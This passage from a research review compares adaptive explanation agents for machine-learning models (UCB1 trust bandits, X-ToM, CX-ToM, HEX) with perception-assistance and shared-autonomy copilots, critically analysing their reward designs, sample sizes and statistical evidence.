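| Saliency maps | 4 | Little difference | Rose, then levelled off |
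| Prototypes | 4 | Policy higher throughout | Rose, then levelled off |
| Both combined | 8 | Policy higher throughout | Kept rising |

Yeung and colleagues conclude that policies based on the auditor's mental model may increase simulatability, depending on the type of explanation. They suggest that the combined experiment had the best results because saliency maps and prototypes give people different information, or because the agent could give each person the type they preferred.

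A simpler possibility is that scores levelled off in the first two experiments because participants had run out of new explanations to look at. Those experiments had only four explanations and five rounds, so everyone saw at least one explanation twice. An agent choosing at random from four explanations will show about three different ones in five rounds on average, compared with about four when it chooses from eight.

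The paper measures improvement with Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size:

d = (mean score in a later round − mean score in the baseline round) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the prototype and combined experiments, both the policy and random selection had medium to large effects (d above 0.5), and the policy's were larger.

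An effect above 0.5 measures how much people improved from the baseline, when they had seen one image of each character, and not how much the agent's choices added. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 2 images, and that the policy group rose from 6 to 7.4 and the random group from 6 to 7.1. Then d would be 0.7 for the policy group and 0.55 for the random group, both medium-sized gains, but the agent's choices would have added only 0.3 images, or 0.15 standard deviations.

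The experiments were probably too small to detect an advantage of that size. If the 488 participants were evenly divided among the six groups, each group had about 81 people. The standard error of the difference between two groups would then be about 0.16 standard deviations, and a difference would need to be about 0.31 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The groups that finished all five rounds must have been smaller. Yeung and colleagues say that their standard errors were high, possibly because explanations affected people differently or because some participants were tired or distracted. They don't report a significance test comparing a policy with random selection.

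The policy groups stayed ahead in every round of the prototype and combined experiments, but the five rounds are not separate pieces of evidence against chance, because the same people took the test each time. If one group happened to contain more quick learners, it would tend to lead in all five rounds.

The choice of test images adds some uncertainty that standard errors across participants don't capture. The test had three false positives, so a single odd image can noticeably change a group's score on them. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by repeatedly resampling both their participants and their test items, with replacement, and checking how much the estimated gain varied. The same calculation on Yeung and colleagues' data would show whether the advantage depended on two or three images.

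### Was it the explanations, and was it the choice?

Participants may have improved after the baseline partly because they saw more images. A participant who has seen one "moon" and one "sun" knows very little about either character, let alone the classifier. The first explanation shows her three more images, which might have helped even without the colours laid over them.

Hase and Bansal reduced this problem by letting people study plain examples before their first forward test, and the explanations then added little. If Yeung and colleagues' participants had first studied a similar set of examples, their gains might have been smaller.

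People may also improve just by taking the same test six times. They never learned the right answers, so they couldn't memorise them, but they could become familiar with the images and notice details they had missed. A group that took the test six times without explanations would have shown how large this effect was.

Dropouts could have a similar effect. The paper plots the average score in each round across all participants, relative to each person's own baseline. If people who were learning little tended to leave early, this average would rise even if nobody who stayed improved. That could contribute to the continued rise in the combined experiment, but it would explain the lead over random selection only if different kinds of people left the two groups.

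Practice and plain examples should help both groups about equally, so they don't explain why the policy did better than random selection. But even if the lead is real, it doesn't show that adapting to the individual caused it. About half of randomly selected explanations cover the classifier's mistakes, and the policy may have selected many more of these. A false positive is an image of one character that the classifier labels as the other, so a newcomer who judges by shape will tend to mispredict the classifier's label. If nearly everyone found the mistakes hardest to predict, a fixed list that alternated between false positives and false negatives might have worked just as well.

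An experiment could separate these possibilities by pairing participants. The agent would choose explanations for one person based on her answers, and her partner would see the same explanations in the same order, regardless of his answers. Both would see the same number of explanations of mistakes, but the agent would adapt only to her errors. If she learned no more than he did, there would be little reason to build an agent that adapts.

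The experiments also don't establish how far the results extend to other classifiers or to auditors who already know the subject, like the radiologist. Yeung and colleagues say that more diverse tasks are needed before anyone can rely on the approach elsewhere.

Participants worked online, so nobody could check whether they were paying attention. Inattention matters more here than in an ordinary survey because the agent uses the answers to choose the next explanation. If a participant clicks through the test at random, the agent will treat her lowest score as a gap in her understanding. Yeung and colleagues suggest adding fatigue and information overload to the agent's state. The agent might then respond to a run of careless answers with a shorter explanation or a break, but it would first need a way to tell carelessness from confusion.

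### Has anyone repeated it or trained the agent?

The program adapted to each person within a session but kept nothing from one person to the next, so the 488th participant faced the same rule as the first. Yeung and colleagues suggest training it with bandit methods or deep reinforcement learning, which they say may need more data on people's behaviour.

As of December 2026, a search found only one paper citing the work, by Reddy and colleagues, which describes it in a single sentence. The search found no replication of the experiments and no trained version of the agent. Several later projects are similar in some respects.

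*HEX* (Lash, 2022) uses deep reinforcement learning to train a policy that produces explanations. For a given input, the policy looks for the smallest change that would bring the model to the point of switching its output. The reward is higher when the changed input is close to that point or just past it, and lower when the change is large or involves many features. People can limit the explanations to features they choose. The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone reads or understands the explanations.

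Rong and colleagues' project is the closest in subject matter. They also chose explanations of an image classifier to fill gaps in people's knowledge, and compared their method with Bayesian Teaching, an earlier method that ignores differences between users. One hundred people each studied 20 saliency maps for a road-sign classifier and 20 for a bird classifier, then predicted each classifier's output on 15 new images.

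On road signs, the people with tailored explanations were 11.5% more accurate, a statistically significant difference. On birds, the two groups did about equally well overall. For the six bird images that the classifier got wrong, the tailored group predicted 46.3% of the outputs correctly, compared with 40.3% for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, because with 50 people in each group, its standard error would be about 4 points if the answers were independent.

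These results are encouraging, but the explanations did not adapt to participants' answers during the session. Rong and colleagues selected them in advance for an imaginary user who could tell apart only two of the four classes, then had participants study two classes first so that they would think like that user. The study provides evidence that explanations aimed at a known gap can help, but little evidence about whether a program can find the gap from a dozen answers.

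An experiment by Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, in *PPS*, comes closer to testing that. Their program explains a simulated robot's behaviour by showing examples of what it does. People predict the robot's next action, and the program uses their answers to estimate what they believe about the robot and to choose further examples that correct those beliefs. Thirty students took part, half of them in a comparison group. Everyone answered quiz questions between explanations, but the program used the answers to choose examples for only one group. This is a better comparison than random selection, because both groups had the benefit of being quizzed and saw examples that an algorithm had picked as informative.

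Afterwards, participants ranked the robot's goals in order of priority. In a navigation task, the group with personalised examples scored 86% on average, compared with 71% in the other group. In a rescue task, the scores were 88% and 77%. Qian and colleagues report both differences as significant. The personalised group also scored higher at predicting single actions, which is closer to simulatability, but Qian and colleagues don't claim that this difference was significant. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Significant effects found in small experiments are also often overestimates, so the true differences may be smaller than reported.

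## What happens when the agent learns from people's responses?

An agent that learns from people's responses gets better at producing whatever its reward measures, whether or not that helps an auditor. Suppose a saliency map shows a radiologist that her X-ray classifier responds to side markers. She can now predict the classifier's output on 8 of 12 images instead of 6, but her trust in it falls from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale. An agent rewarded for her correct predictions will learn to show this map more often, while one rewarded for her trust will learn to stop showing it.

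Yeung and colleagues proposed the first kind of reward but did not train an agent with it. Researchers who trained explanation programs mostly used other rewards, often because they had other aims.

### Learning which evidence doctors trust

*What is Interpretable?* (Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar, 2018) used a bandit algorithm to search for the evidence that would most increase doctors' trust in a model. The model was a neural network that estimates a heart failure patient's risk of dying within a year. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 73% of the time, compared with 69% for a risk score that doctors already use. The researchers argue that even an understandable model is useless if doctors don't trust it enough to use it.

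The first part of the experiment had eight sequences of evidence about the network as a whole. All eight described the data and reported the network's accuracy. Together they covered every combination of three optional items: an account of how the researchers built and trained the network, linear formulas that approximate it, and decision trees that approximate it. The second part had six sequences about individual patients. Some included an interactive tool that showed how changing two of a patient's features would change the predicted risk, and some revealed whether the patient had survived.

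Doctors rated their trust from 1 to 5, and the rating was the reward. To choose sequences, the researchers used an algorithm called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", which comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. UCB1 tries every option once. After that, it always picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

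where t is the number of the current choice, n is how often the algorithm has picked that option so far, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The second term is a bonus for options the algorithm knows little about. It shrinks each time the algorithm picks the option and creeps up while the algorithm neglects it.

Suppose the algorithm is about to make its tenth choice. It has shown sequence A five times with an average rating of 0.7, sequence B three times with an average of 0.6, and sequence C once, for a rating of 0.4. Adding the bonuses of 0.96, 1.24 and 2.15 gives totals of 1.66, 1.84 and 2.55. The algorithm shows C, the sequence with the worst rating, because a single rating is weak evidence of its quality.

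Over a long run, UCB1 wastes few choices on poor options. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives a limit on its expected regret, which is the reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time. With K options, and a gap of Δ between the average rewards of the best and second-best, the regret after n choices is at most

(8K ÷ Δ) ln n + 5K

The logarithm makes this limit grow very slowly, but the limit starts high. With eight sequences and a gap of 0.1, it is about 1,700 after 14 choices, even though the agent can't lose more than 14 in total when each rating is between 0 and 1.

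Fourteen doctors took part. If each rated one sequence in the first part, the algorithm used eight doctors to try every sequence once and had six left. At the fourteenth choice, it would still choose a sequence it had shown once over one it had shown twice, unless the latter's average rating was higher by at least two-thirds of the scale, so it had barely begun to use what it had learned.

Lahav and colleagues also asked 30 computer scientists with a background in machine learning to predict how the average doctor would respond. These experts expected doctors to have the most trust after the sequence that contained everything except the account of training, but doctors rated four other sequences higher. In the second part, the interactive tool seemed to raise doctors' trust considerably, while the patients' outcomes seemed to raise it only slightly. The experts had predicted the reverse.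 Doctors also found the linear formulas the least useful evidence about the network as a whole, although the experts had expected them to be about as persuasive as the decision trees.

In the first part, the sequence that included all five items got a lower average trust rating than shorter ones. Lahav and colleagues suggest that it may have overloaded the doctors.

All of these comparisons are very uncertain. With 14 doctors and eight sequences, each average in the first part may come from about two people. If the doctors' ratings had been random, the experts' favourite would have come behind three or four of the other seven sequences on average, which is close to its actual result. The researchers say they need more participants to get statistically significant results.

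They also wanted to learn what is interpretable "to different users", but UCB1 can't do that on its own, because it looks for the one sequence with the best average reward and uses no information about the doctor. If cardiologists wanted decision trees and family doctors wanted the interactive tool, the algorithm would end up choosing whichever the larger group preferred.

A high trust rating is a reasonable goal if the model deserves trust, but an auditor is trying to find out whether it does. In the second part, the patient's outcome was the item that could directly expose a wrong prediction. If the model were worse, showing outcomes might well reduce trust, and the algorithm would then learn to leave them out.

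### A game with blurred images

Akula and colleagues named their program X-ToM after theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else believes. They trained it through a game with online workers. The player sees a blurred photograph and has to work out, for instance, whether the person in it is walking or running. X-ToM has the sharp photograph and the output of a vision system that detects body parts. The player picks a question from a list, such as "Where is the left arm?", and X-ToM answers by unblurring a circular patch of the photograph, called a bubble.

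X-ToM keeps an estimate of what the player has understood so far, in the form of a graph of body parts and how they relate. The estimate starts empty. After each question, the program looks for the graph that is most probable given the conversation, using Bayes' rule:

p(graph | conversation) ∝ p(latest question | earlier bubbles, graph) × p(earlier bubbles | graph) × p(graph)

All of these probabilities also depend on the task. The last factor is the same for every graph, so all graphs start out equally likely. The program estimates the other two factors from how often the same questions and bubbles came up in games with other people. If players who have already found the left arm rarely ask where it is, that question is evidence that this player hasn't found it.

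The agent's state consists of this estimate, the vision system's output, the latest question and the bubbles shown so far. Its action is to choose the next bubble, including the body part to show, one of three sizes and one of three levels of sharpness. It also chooses which of the vision system's three methods to illustrate: detecting a part directly, inferring it from smaller parts (an upper body from two arms and a torso), or inferring it from a larger one (a right leg from the outline of the lower body). Finally, it chooses how the bubble relates to earlier ones, for instance by adding detail or moving to a new part.

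After each bubble, the player tries to solve the task, then rates her confidence and her satisfaction with the bubbles from 1 to 5. The reward after i bubbles is

r = (1 ÷ i) × exp(success × confidence × satisfaction ÷ C)

Success is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so confidence in a wrong answer lowers the reward. C is the cost of the bubbles so far:

C = 1/b₁ + 1/b₂ + … + 1/bᵢ

where b measures how much a bubble reveals and increases with its size and sharpness.

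In this cost formula, b is in the denominator, so a bubble that reveals more adds less to the cost. This contradicts Akula and colleagues' statement that a large C means the bubbles have revealed a lot. With the sizes and sharpness levels in the paper, the smallest and blurriest bubble adds about 0.34 to the cost, and the largest and sharpest adds about 0.14. When the player is right, the formula therefore favours a few large, sharp bubbles. Akula and colleagues warn against such bubbles, because one big enough to show the wrist and the elbow makes it hard to tell whether the vision system can locate the wrist exactly.

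The mistake may be only in the printed formula, not in the program. If a player solves the task after ten medium bubbles and gives two ratings of 4, the formula yields a reward of about 2,000, but the average reward in the paper's tests was below 1. The researchers probably rescaled the reward or used a different version of the formula.

They trained X-ToM with an actor-critic method, which has two parts. The actor is a neural network that gives each possible bubble a probability, based on the state. The critic estimates how much reward to expect. For a state s and a bubble a, training uses the difference

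A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the expected reward after showing that bubble and V is the reward to expect from the state in general. If A is positive, training makes the actor more likely to choose that bubble in similar states, and if A is negative, less likely. Without V, every bubble would look good on an easy photograph, even the useless ones.

Early in training, the program picked a random bubble 60% of the time, so that it would try bubbles the actor rated as unpromising. The researchers gradually reduced this share to zero. They also stored past games and trained on them repeatedly, to learn more from each one. They report that the policy stabilized after 3,500 workers had played, but also that about 2,400 different people contributed in all, so the larger figure presumably counts some people more than once.

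### What X-ToM's players learned

Akula and colleagues tested whether the estimate of the player's understanding was useful by training a second version without it and trying each version in 500 new games. Players solved 81.3% of the tasks with the full version and 77.1% with the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But the full version needed an average of only 10.5 bubbles, compared with 28 for the second. This is good evidence that a program can save people time by keeping track of what they know. It is also slightly surprising, because the program calculates the estimate from questions and bubbles that the second version presumably received too. A clear summary of the conversation seems to have helped the network more than the raw record did.

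Another comparison shows how the reward can rise without people doing better at the task. When three graduate students chose the bubbles they considered most appropriate, players in 100 games solved 78.9% of the tasks with an average of 6 bubbles. X-ToM's success rate was about the same and its conversations were longer, yet it received a significantly higher reward, 0.91 compared with 0.62. If the formula is roughly as printed, shorter conversations should lead to a higher reward, so the extra reward would have to come mainly from the players' confidence and satisfaction or from the kind of bubbles they saw.

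None of this measures how well players understood the vision system. A player can tell from an unblurred leg that someone is running without learning which legs the system can detect. The reward may also discourage the explanations an auditor needs most. If the system mistakes a tree branch for an arm, a bubble on the branch exposes the mistake but doesn't help the player recognise the action. An agent whose reward depends on the player's success would learn to avoid such bubbles.

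Akula and colleagues later measured understanding in a separate experiment with 120 people from a university's psychology participant pool. One group used the trained X-ToM, another saw only the vision system's answers, and a third saw the answers with saliency maps. Everyone then looked at new, sharp photographs and predicted what the vision system would do, for example by selecting the images in which it would correctly detect the left arm.

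The X-ToM group had significantly higher justified trust, both positive and negative, so they were better at predicting when the system would succeed and when it would fail. The saliency maps were no better than the answers alone. The X-ToM group also found the explanations more useful, more sufficient and better in their level of detail. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their confidence or how understandable the explanations were.

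This is an encouraging result for an agent whose training did not reward understanding of the system. But the groups differed in both the kind of explanation they saw and how a program chose it. X-ToM's bubbles illustrated the vision system's three methods, and the researchers based the test questions on the same three methods. A group that saw the same kinds of bubbles in a fixed or random order would have shown how much the learned policy added. The version without the estimate of the player's understanding would also have been a useful comparison, but the researchers used it only in the game.

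### Rewarding correct answers about the model

Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, chose a reward much closer to what an auditor wants. Their program explains an image classifier by showing the smallest set of visual features to add or remove to change its output from one class to another. To turn "goat" into "sheep", for example, it might add wool and remove the beard and horns. A classifier with many classes has too many pairs to show them all, so the agent learns which alternative classes to offer for comparison.

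After each explanation, the program asks the person which features were important to the classifier. A correct answer earns the agent a positive reward and a wrong answer earns it a negative one, with a higher reward for shorter conversations. Recognising the animal or liking the explanation doesn't earn the agent this reward. However, the person could learn to answer these questions and still be unable to predict the classifier's next mistake.

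The researchers trained the policy with 15 people and tested it with others. Participants studied 25 images, then predicted the classifier's output on 8 new ones without seeing explanations. The table gives their justified trust scores.

| Group | No explanation | Explanations chosen at random | Explanations chosen by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 21.4% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| People with a background in computer vision | 28.1% | 70.5% | 74.5% |

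The explanations made a very large difference, but the policy added only 3 or 4 points. If each score is the percentage of correct predictions, the 3-point gain among the 12 non-experts is about 3 answers out of 96, and the 4-point gain among the 5 experts is fewer than 2 out of 40. The paper reports standard deviations of around 1 or 2 points, which are hard to reconcile with an eight-image test, because one answer would change a person's score by 12.5 points.

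The researchers repeated the comparison with two other classifiers, using even smaller groups of four non-experts and two experts. The policy did better each time, by 1 to 4 points. If it made no difference, it would lead in all six comparisons about once in 64 attempts, so the results are some evidence of a small advantage.

It is less clear that the advantage comes from adapting to the individual. *CX-ToM* gives an example in which the program compares "woman" with "man" for someone who already trusts the classifier to recognise people, and "woman" with "deer" for someone who doesn't. But the paper says the policy's state records which classes the conversation has covered, and doesn't mention whether it also records if the person's answers were right. Such a policy could learn which comparisons are generally most instructive and show them to everyone, as a fixed list would.

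### Explanations that match what a person expects

HEX, the program by Lash, learns without human responses. Its reward favours small changes that bring an input to the model's decision boundary, where the output switches. If x is the original input and z is a change to it, the reward is

r = −4(f(x + z) − ω − ε)² + 10F − ‖z‖ − k ÷ p

Here f is the model's predicted probability and ω is the threshold between the two classes, which is 0.5 in the experiments. The small number ε places the target just past the threshold. F is 1 if the class changes and 0 otherwise, so the agent earns 10 points for crossing the threshold. The last two terms penalize the size of the change, ‖z‖, and the number of features it affects, k out of p.

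HEX represents the person only as a list of the features she considers acceptable in an explanation. It sets the change to zero for every other feature, a step that Lash calls "0-distrust projection". This guarantees that no explanation mentions a feature outside her list.

Lash's experiments used simulated people rather than real ones, with some features randomly marked as unacceptable. The share marked was 10%, 50% or 90% according to the text, but 30%, 50% or 70% according to the results tables. In 14 of 25 combinations of dataset and model, a version of HEX barred from using the marked features got closer to the decision boundary than any of the unrestricted methods, which used between 49% and 87% of those features. So the restriction often did not prevent HEX from finding the boundary, but the experiments can't show whether anyone understood the model better.

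The restriction could be harmful for an auditor. Suppose the radiologist lists the features she expects a COVID-19 classifier to use, all of them in the lungs, and doesn't think to include side markers. HEX will explain every output in terms of the lungs. The explanations will be true in a narrow sense, because the changes they describe would bring the classifier to its threshold. But she won't learn from them that moving a side marker would have reached the threshold more easily.

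This also undermines the purpose Lash gives for explanations, which is to let a person check whether the reasons for a prediction make sense and disregard the prediction if they don't. Once the program has removed every reason she would object to, almost every prediction will pass her check.

A restricted list can still be useful. An explanation that changes a person's age is of little help if she wants to know how to get a loan. An auditor could also benefit from seeing the restricted and unrestricted explanations together. If reaching the threshold takes a large change when only the lungs can be altered, but a tiny one when all features can, the classifier probably relies on something outside her list.

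### When preference and performance conflict

In the second driving experiment by Silva and colleagues, 60 people received advice at each intersection, and a program chose whether to explain the advice with a sentence, a map of image features or a decision tree.

The program kept two records for each form of explanation. One counted how often the participant said she would like to see that form again. The other counted how often she took the best turn after seeing it. A hand-written formula turned each record into probabilities. For each form, the program calculated

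negative results × (all results ÷ positive results)

then divided by the number of forms that had at least one negative result. The higher the figure, the less often the program chose that form.

Suppose a participant has seen each form ten times and taken a wrong turn four times with maps, twice with decision trees and once with sentences. The figures before division are 6.7 for maps, 2.5 for decision trees and 1.1 for sentences. After division and conversion into probabilities, the program would choose sentences about 56% of the time, decision trees 35% and maps 9%. Because it still occasionally chooses the less successful forms, it can detect whether the participant gets better at using them.

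A "balanced" program combined the two sets of probabilities:

λ × preference probabilities + (1 − λ) × performance probabilities

A neural network predicted which way the participant would turn. When it gave the correct turn a high probability, λ was high and the program mostly followed her preferences. When a mistake seemed likely, λ was low and the program mostly chose what had worked for her before.

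Each participant tried the balanced program and one of four alternatives. The program that followed only preferences got significantly more positive responses during the drive, but its users also accepted significantly more wrong advice and took longer routes. Afterwards, they seemed to think the balanced program had suited their preferences better, although that difference isn't reported as significant.

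The balanced program did not clearly improve on one that considered only performance, or on one that always used sentences. With about 15 people in each comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, so it doesn't show that these programs were equally good. The experiment does give a reason not to train an explanation agent on the rating a person gives right after an explanation.

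Silva and colleagues list as a limitation that their program had to know the best turn, which may be hard to determine outside a simulation. This is less of a problem for an explanation agent, which only has to run the predictive model to check whether the auditor has predicted an output correctly.

### The cost of asking people

The table compares the rewards and the number of people whose responses went into training.

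| Program | What earns a high reward | People in training |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure evidence (Lahav and colleagues) | A doctor's trust in the model | 14 |
| X-ToM (Akula and colleagues) | Success at recognising a blurred image, confidence, satisfaction and few bubbles | About 3,500, probably with repeats |
| *CX-ToM* | Correct answers about the features that mattered to the classifier, after few explanations | 15 |
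| HEX (Lash) | A small change that just crosses the decision boundary | None |
| Yeung and colleagues' proposal | Correct predictions of the model's outputs | Not yet trained |

An agent can learn people's preferences from relatively few responses. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) learned them from people's choices between explanations. It found that after 30 choices, people preferred the learned explanations to those of a comparison method in 70.7% of cases, and that 20 further choices brought no improvement. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026), a survey of systems that recommend products or media, proposes using people's comparisons and ratings to train these systems to explain their recommendations. It also suggests letting people mark particular errors in an explanation, which would at least identify what was wrong.

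Correct predictions take longer to collect than satisfaction ratings. In Yeung and colleagues' design, the auditor has to predict twelve outputs after every explanation, while a rating takes one click. The agent also has to learn about many states. Each of the four local scores can take four values, so with a five-point satisfaction scale there are 5 × 4⁴ = 1,280 possible states. With eight explanations, that makes 10,240 combinations of state and explanation. If each person saw five explanations, trying every combination once would take at least 2,048 people.

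A neural network could manage with fewer, because it can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. But one person's twelve answers are a noisy measure of how well an explanation worked, so the agent would need to see similar cases many times. Of these, only X-ToM's training gives a realistic idea of the scale. If 3,500 people each saw five explanations and made twelve predictions after each, they would make 210,000 predictions, which would take about 580 hours at ten seconds each. A researcher could pay online workers for that much time, but would struggle to get it from radiologists. A classifier that needed different explanations might also require repeating most of the training.

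## How does explaining a model differ from helping someone control something?

An agent that explains a model succeeds when a person can predict what the model will do, while an agent that helps with control succeeds when the person's task goes well, whether or not she understands anything better. The two are easy to confuse because both may estimate what a person believes and then choose what to show her.

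### Three objectives

An explanation agent tries to reduce the share of test inputs on which the auditor's guess gᵢ differs from the model's output f(xᵢ):

1 − S = (number of inputs for which gᵢ ≠ f(xᵢ)) ÷ n

The reward that Yeung and colleagues used, the number of correct predictions out of twelve, expresses the same aim on a different scale.

A perception assistant helps a person work out what is happening around her. Let b(s) be the probability that the assistant gives to each possible state s of the world, and h(s) the probability that the person gives to it. The assistant tries to reduce

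D(b ‖ h) = Σ b(s) × ln(b(s) ÷ h(s))

where the sum runs over all the states. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is zero when the two sets of beliefs are identical, and large when the person thinks something very unlikely that the assistant thinks likely.

A shared-control agent operates a machine together with a person. It tries to increase the expected value of the same discounted sum as before, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, but the rewards now come from results in the task, such as a safe landing.

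| | Explanation agent | Perception assistant | Shared-control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Auditor's predictions match the model's outputs | User's beliefs match the state of the world | High task reward |
| What the program can change | The explanation | What the user sees or hears | What the machine does |
| Direct test of success | Predictions on new inputs | Beliefs at that moment | Landings, crashes, time taken |

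### A loan model that rejects good applicants

Suppose a bank's model recommends whether to grant loans, and it wrongly rejects self-employed people who would repay but whose income varies from month to month. A loan officer makes the final decisions on 20 applications. The model is right about ten and makes this mistake on the other ten.

An assistant that earns reward for good decisions benefits from helping the officer avoid the model's error. It could show her each self-employed applicant's savings and repayment history, and put the model's recommendation at the bottom of the page. If she approves all ten and also gets the other ten right, the assistant earns the maximum reward. But she may not have noticed that the model disagreed with her. If she assumes that the model recommended whatever she decided, she will be right about its outputs for only 10 of the 20 applicants, so S is 0.5.

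An explanation agent gets no reward for those ten applicants unless she predicts that the model will reject them. It would do better to show her two applicants who differ only in how steady their income is, one accepted and one rejected. If she then predicts nine of the ten wrong rejections and all ten of the other outputs, S rises to 0.95. The agent's reward is the same whether she approves all the self-employed applicants or trusts the model, rejects them and gets only half of her decisions right.

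A perception assistant would try to help her judge accurately whether each applicant will repay. The state of the world here is the applicant's finances, and the model's recommendation matters only as evidence about them.

Of the three assistants, the one that improves decisions is the most useful to the applicants. But if the bank asked the officer after 20 good decisions whether the model could handle applications by itself, she might say yes.

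### Correcting what a person believes

In 2020, Reddy and colleagues built a perception assistant using a method they called assistive state estimation. People can misjudge a situation even when the information is available to them. A program can't edit their beliefs directly, but it can influence those beliefs by changing what people see.

At each moment, the program estimates the state of the world from the true observations and predicts what the person would believe after seeing each possible display. It picks the display with the lowest KL divergence between its own estimate and the person's predicted belief. Suppose the program is 90% sure that a spacecraft is tilting. An accurate display would leave the pilot 50% sure, a slightly exaggerated one 85% sure and a heavily exaggerated one 99% sure. The divergences are 0.37, 0.01 and 0.14, so the program exaggerates slightly. Heavy exaggeration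 would make the pilot too certain.

To make these predictions, the program needs a model of how the person forms beliefs, which it learns from her past actions. After each attempt at a task, she says what she was trying to do, and the program works out how a skilled person would pursue that goal. If θ describes her bias, the probability of an action is

p(action | what she saw, θ) = Σ π(action | s) × h(s | what she saw, θ)

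where π(action | s) is how often a skilled person who knew the true state would take that action. The program chooses the θ that makes all her recorded actions most probable. In other words, it assumes that she acted sensibly on whatever she believed, and looks for beliefs that would make sense of what she did. This assumption can mislead it. A pilot who sees a tilt perfectly well but is slow to press the key may look like one who hasn't noticed it.

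Twelve people each tried four tasks. In two of them, the researchers specified the bias in advance:

- **Reading digits.** People saw a handwritten digit one row of pixels at a time and guessed what it was after each row. Their average accuracy was 74.2% when the program chose the rows and 71.7% when the rows came in random order, a small but statistically significant difference.
- **Driving.** In a racing game, the picture repeatedly froze for about a quarter of a second. The program filled the gaps with predicted images, and people scored significantly better. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75.

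In the other two tasks, the program had to learn the bias. In one, people had to find their way around a grid of 25 squares, using messages that named an object straight ahead. The researchers had left some objects off people's maps. A version of the program that did no learning kept naming these objects, because each stood in only one place and would have been an excellent landmark for someone who knew about it. The learning version found that people were ignoring them and named landmarks on the map instead. People then reached their goals significantly faster than without help. However, the program pooled data from several participants because one person's actions were too noisy, so it learned a bias that the researchers had given to everyone, which is easier than discovering an individual's own.

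### The distorted tilt indicator

The last task was Lunar Lander, a game in which people fired thrusters to keep a descending spacecraft level. The researchers made the craft hard to see so that people would rely on a separate tilt indicator, which the program could rotate.

The program inferred that people saw the tilt as smaller than it was, so it exaggerated the indicator. For example, if a pilot perceives every tilt as half its real size, the indicator has to show 20° for her to see a 10° tilt correctly. The actual correction followed a curve and differed from person to person. People kept the craft significantly more level with the distorted indicator than with the accurate one. They also agreed more strongly that they could tell when it was tilted (6.33 out of 7, compared with 5.67).

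The distorted indicator may therefore have given people more accurate beliefs about the angle, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Everyone flew ten times with the accurate indicator and then ten times with the distorted one, so practice could have helped. Reddy and colleagues reply that performance was fairly steady during the first ten flights and improved sharply when the distortion began. But an exaggerated tilt might make people react sooner without changing what they believe about the angle. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure real users' beliefs.

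The evidence about beliefs comes from simulated users. In an indoor navigation task, the typical probability these users assigned to their true position rose from about 18% to 49%, and they reached the goal 100% of the time, up from 73%.

It is also unclear how much the distorted indicator improved landings, because the researchers measured the craft's tilt but did not report how many people landed safely. People's agreement that they could straighten the craft before it tilted out of control rose only slightly, from 4.42 to 4.58.

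This method doesn't teach the pilot to read an accurate indicator. If the program stopped working, she would presumably underestimate the tilt again, or overestimate it if she had got used to the exaggeration. That may be acceptable in a cockpit where the program is always on. But an auditor needs knowledge she can use without the explanation agent, so it is harder to say whether the agent may distort an explanation to produce correct predictions.

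### Sharing the controls

Two years earlier, the same researchers had used Lunar Lander to test a more direct kind of help. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), a program changed the pilot's commands instead of the display. Shared autonomy combines a person's input with automatic control. The program, or "copilot", could learn to fly steadily, but only the human pilot could see the flags that marked the landing site.

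The copilot's reward had two parts:

R = R(general) + R(feedback)

The general part of the reward penalised speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the pilot wants to land. The feedback part depended on whether the pilot succeeded, which a person can signal by pressing a button at the end. Nobody told the copilot where the landing site was. It received the pilot's commands along with its other observations, and learned which actions led to success.

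A copilot that always took the action it considered best would often ignore the pilot. She could then no longer see the effects of her own commands and correct them. The researchers therefore had the copilot keep every action that satisfied

Q′(action) ≥ (1 − α) × Q′(best action)

and carry out the one closest to the pilot's command. Q′ is the expected future reward, measured from that of the worst action, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the copilot tolerates.

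Suppose the best action has a Q′ of 10 and α is 0.6, so the threshold is 4. If the pilot's command has a Q′ of 5, the copilot leaves it unchanged, even though a much better action is available. If the command has a Q′ of 3, the copilot substitutes the most similar action with a Q′ of at least 4. The copilot accepts only the best action when α is 0, and accepts any command when α is 1.

Twelve people flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot, and the researchers varied which came first. With the copilot, every participant landed at the right site significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. The copilot crashed even less when it flew alone, but it also succeeded less often because it had no information about where to land. Participants said the copilot was somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft.

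Four other people then flew a real drone, which they had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. They too did significantly better with the copilot, though the researchers call this evidence mainly anecdotal. They typically turned the drone towards the object and then let the copilot fly. This sensible division of labour worked without anyone learning how the copilot flew.

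### What assistance research does now

More recent systems apply shared control to harder tasks. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a copilot that makes small corrections while a person operates a robot arm remotely, as described in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*. The copilot learned in simulation with a stand-in trained to imitate a human operator from less than five minutes of recorded commands. As in the 2018 study, the reward depended on the task, and the copilot had to infer the goal from the commands. Sixteen people tried it on fitting gears, inserting pegs or threading nuts. They succeeded more often with the copilot than without it, by up to 30% for the nuts. One weakness is that the stand-in behaves as if nobody were helping, while real operators may change what they do once they have a copilot.

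*SAFe-Copilot* (2025) applies shared control to driving. In one mode, the program chooses between the driver's plan and an autonomous driving system's plan.

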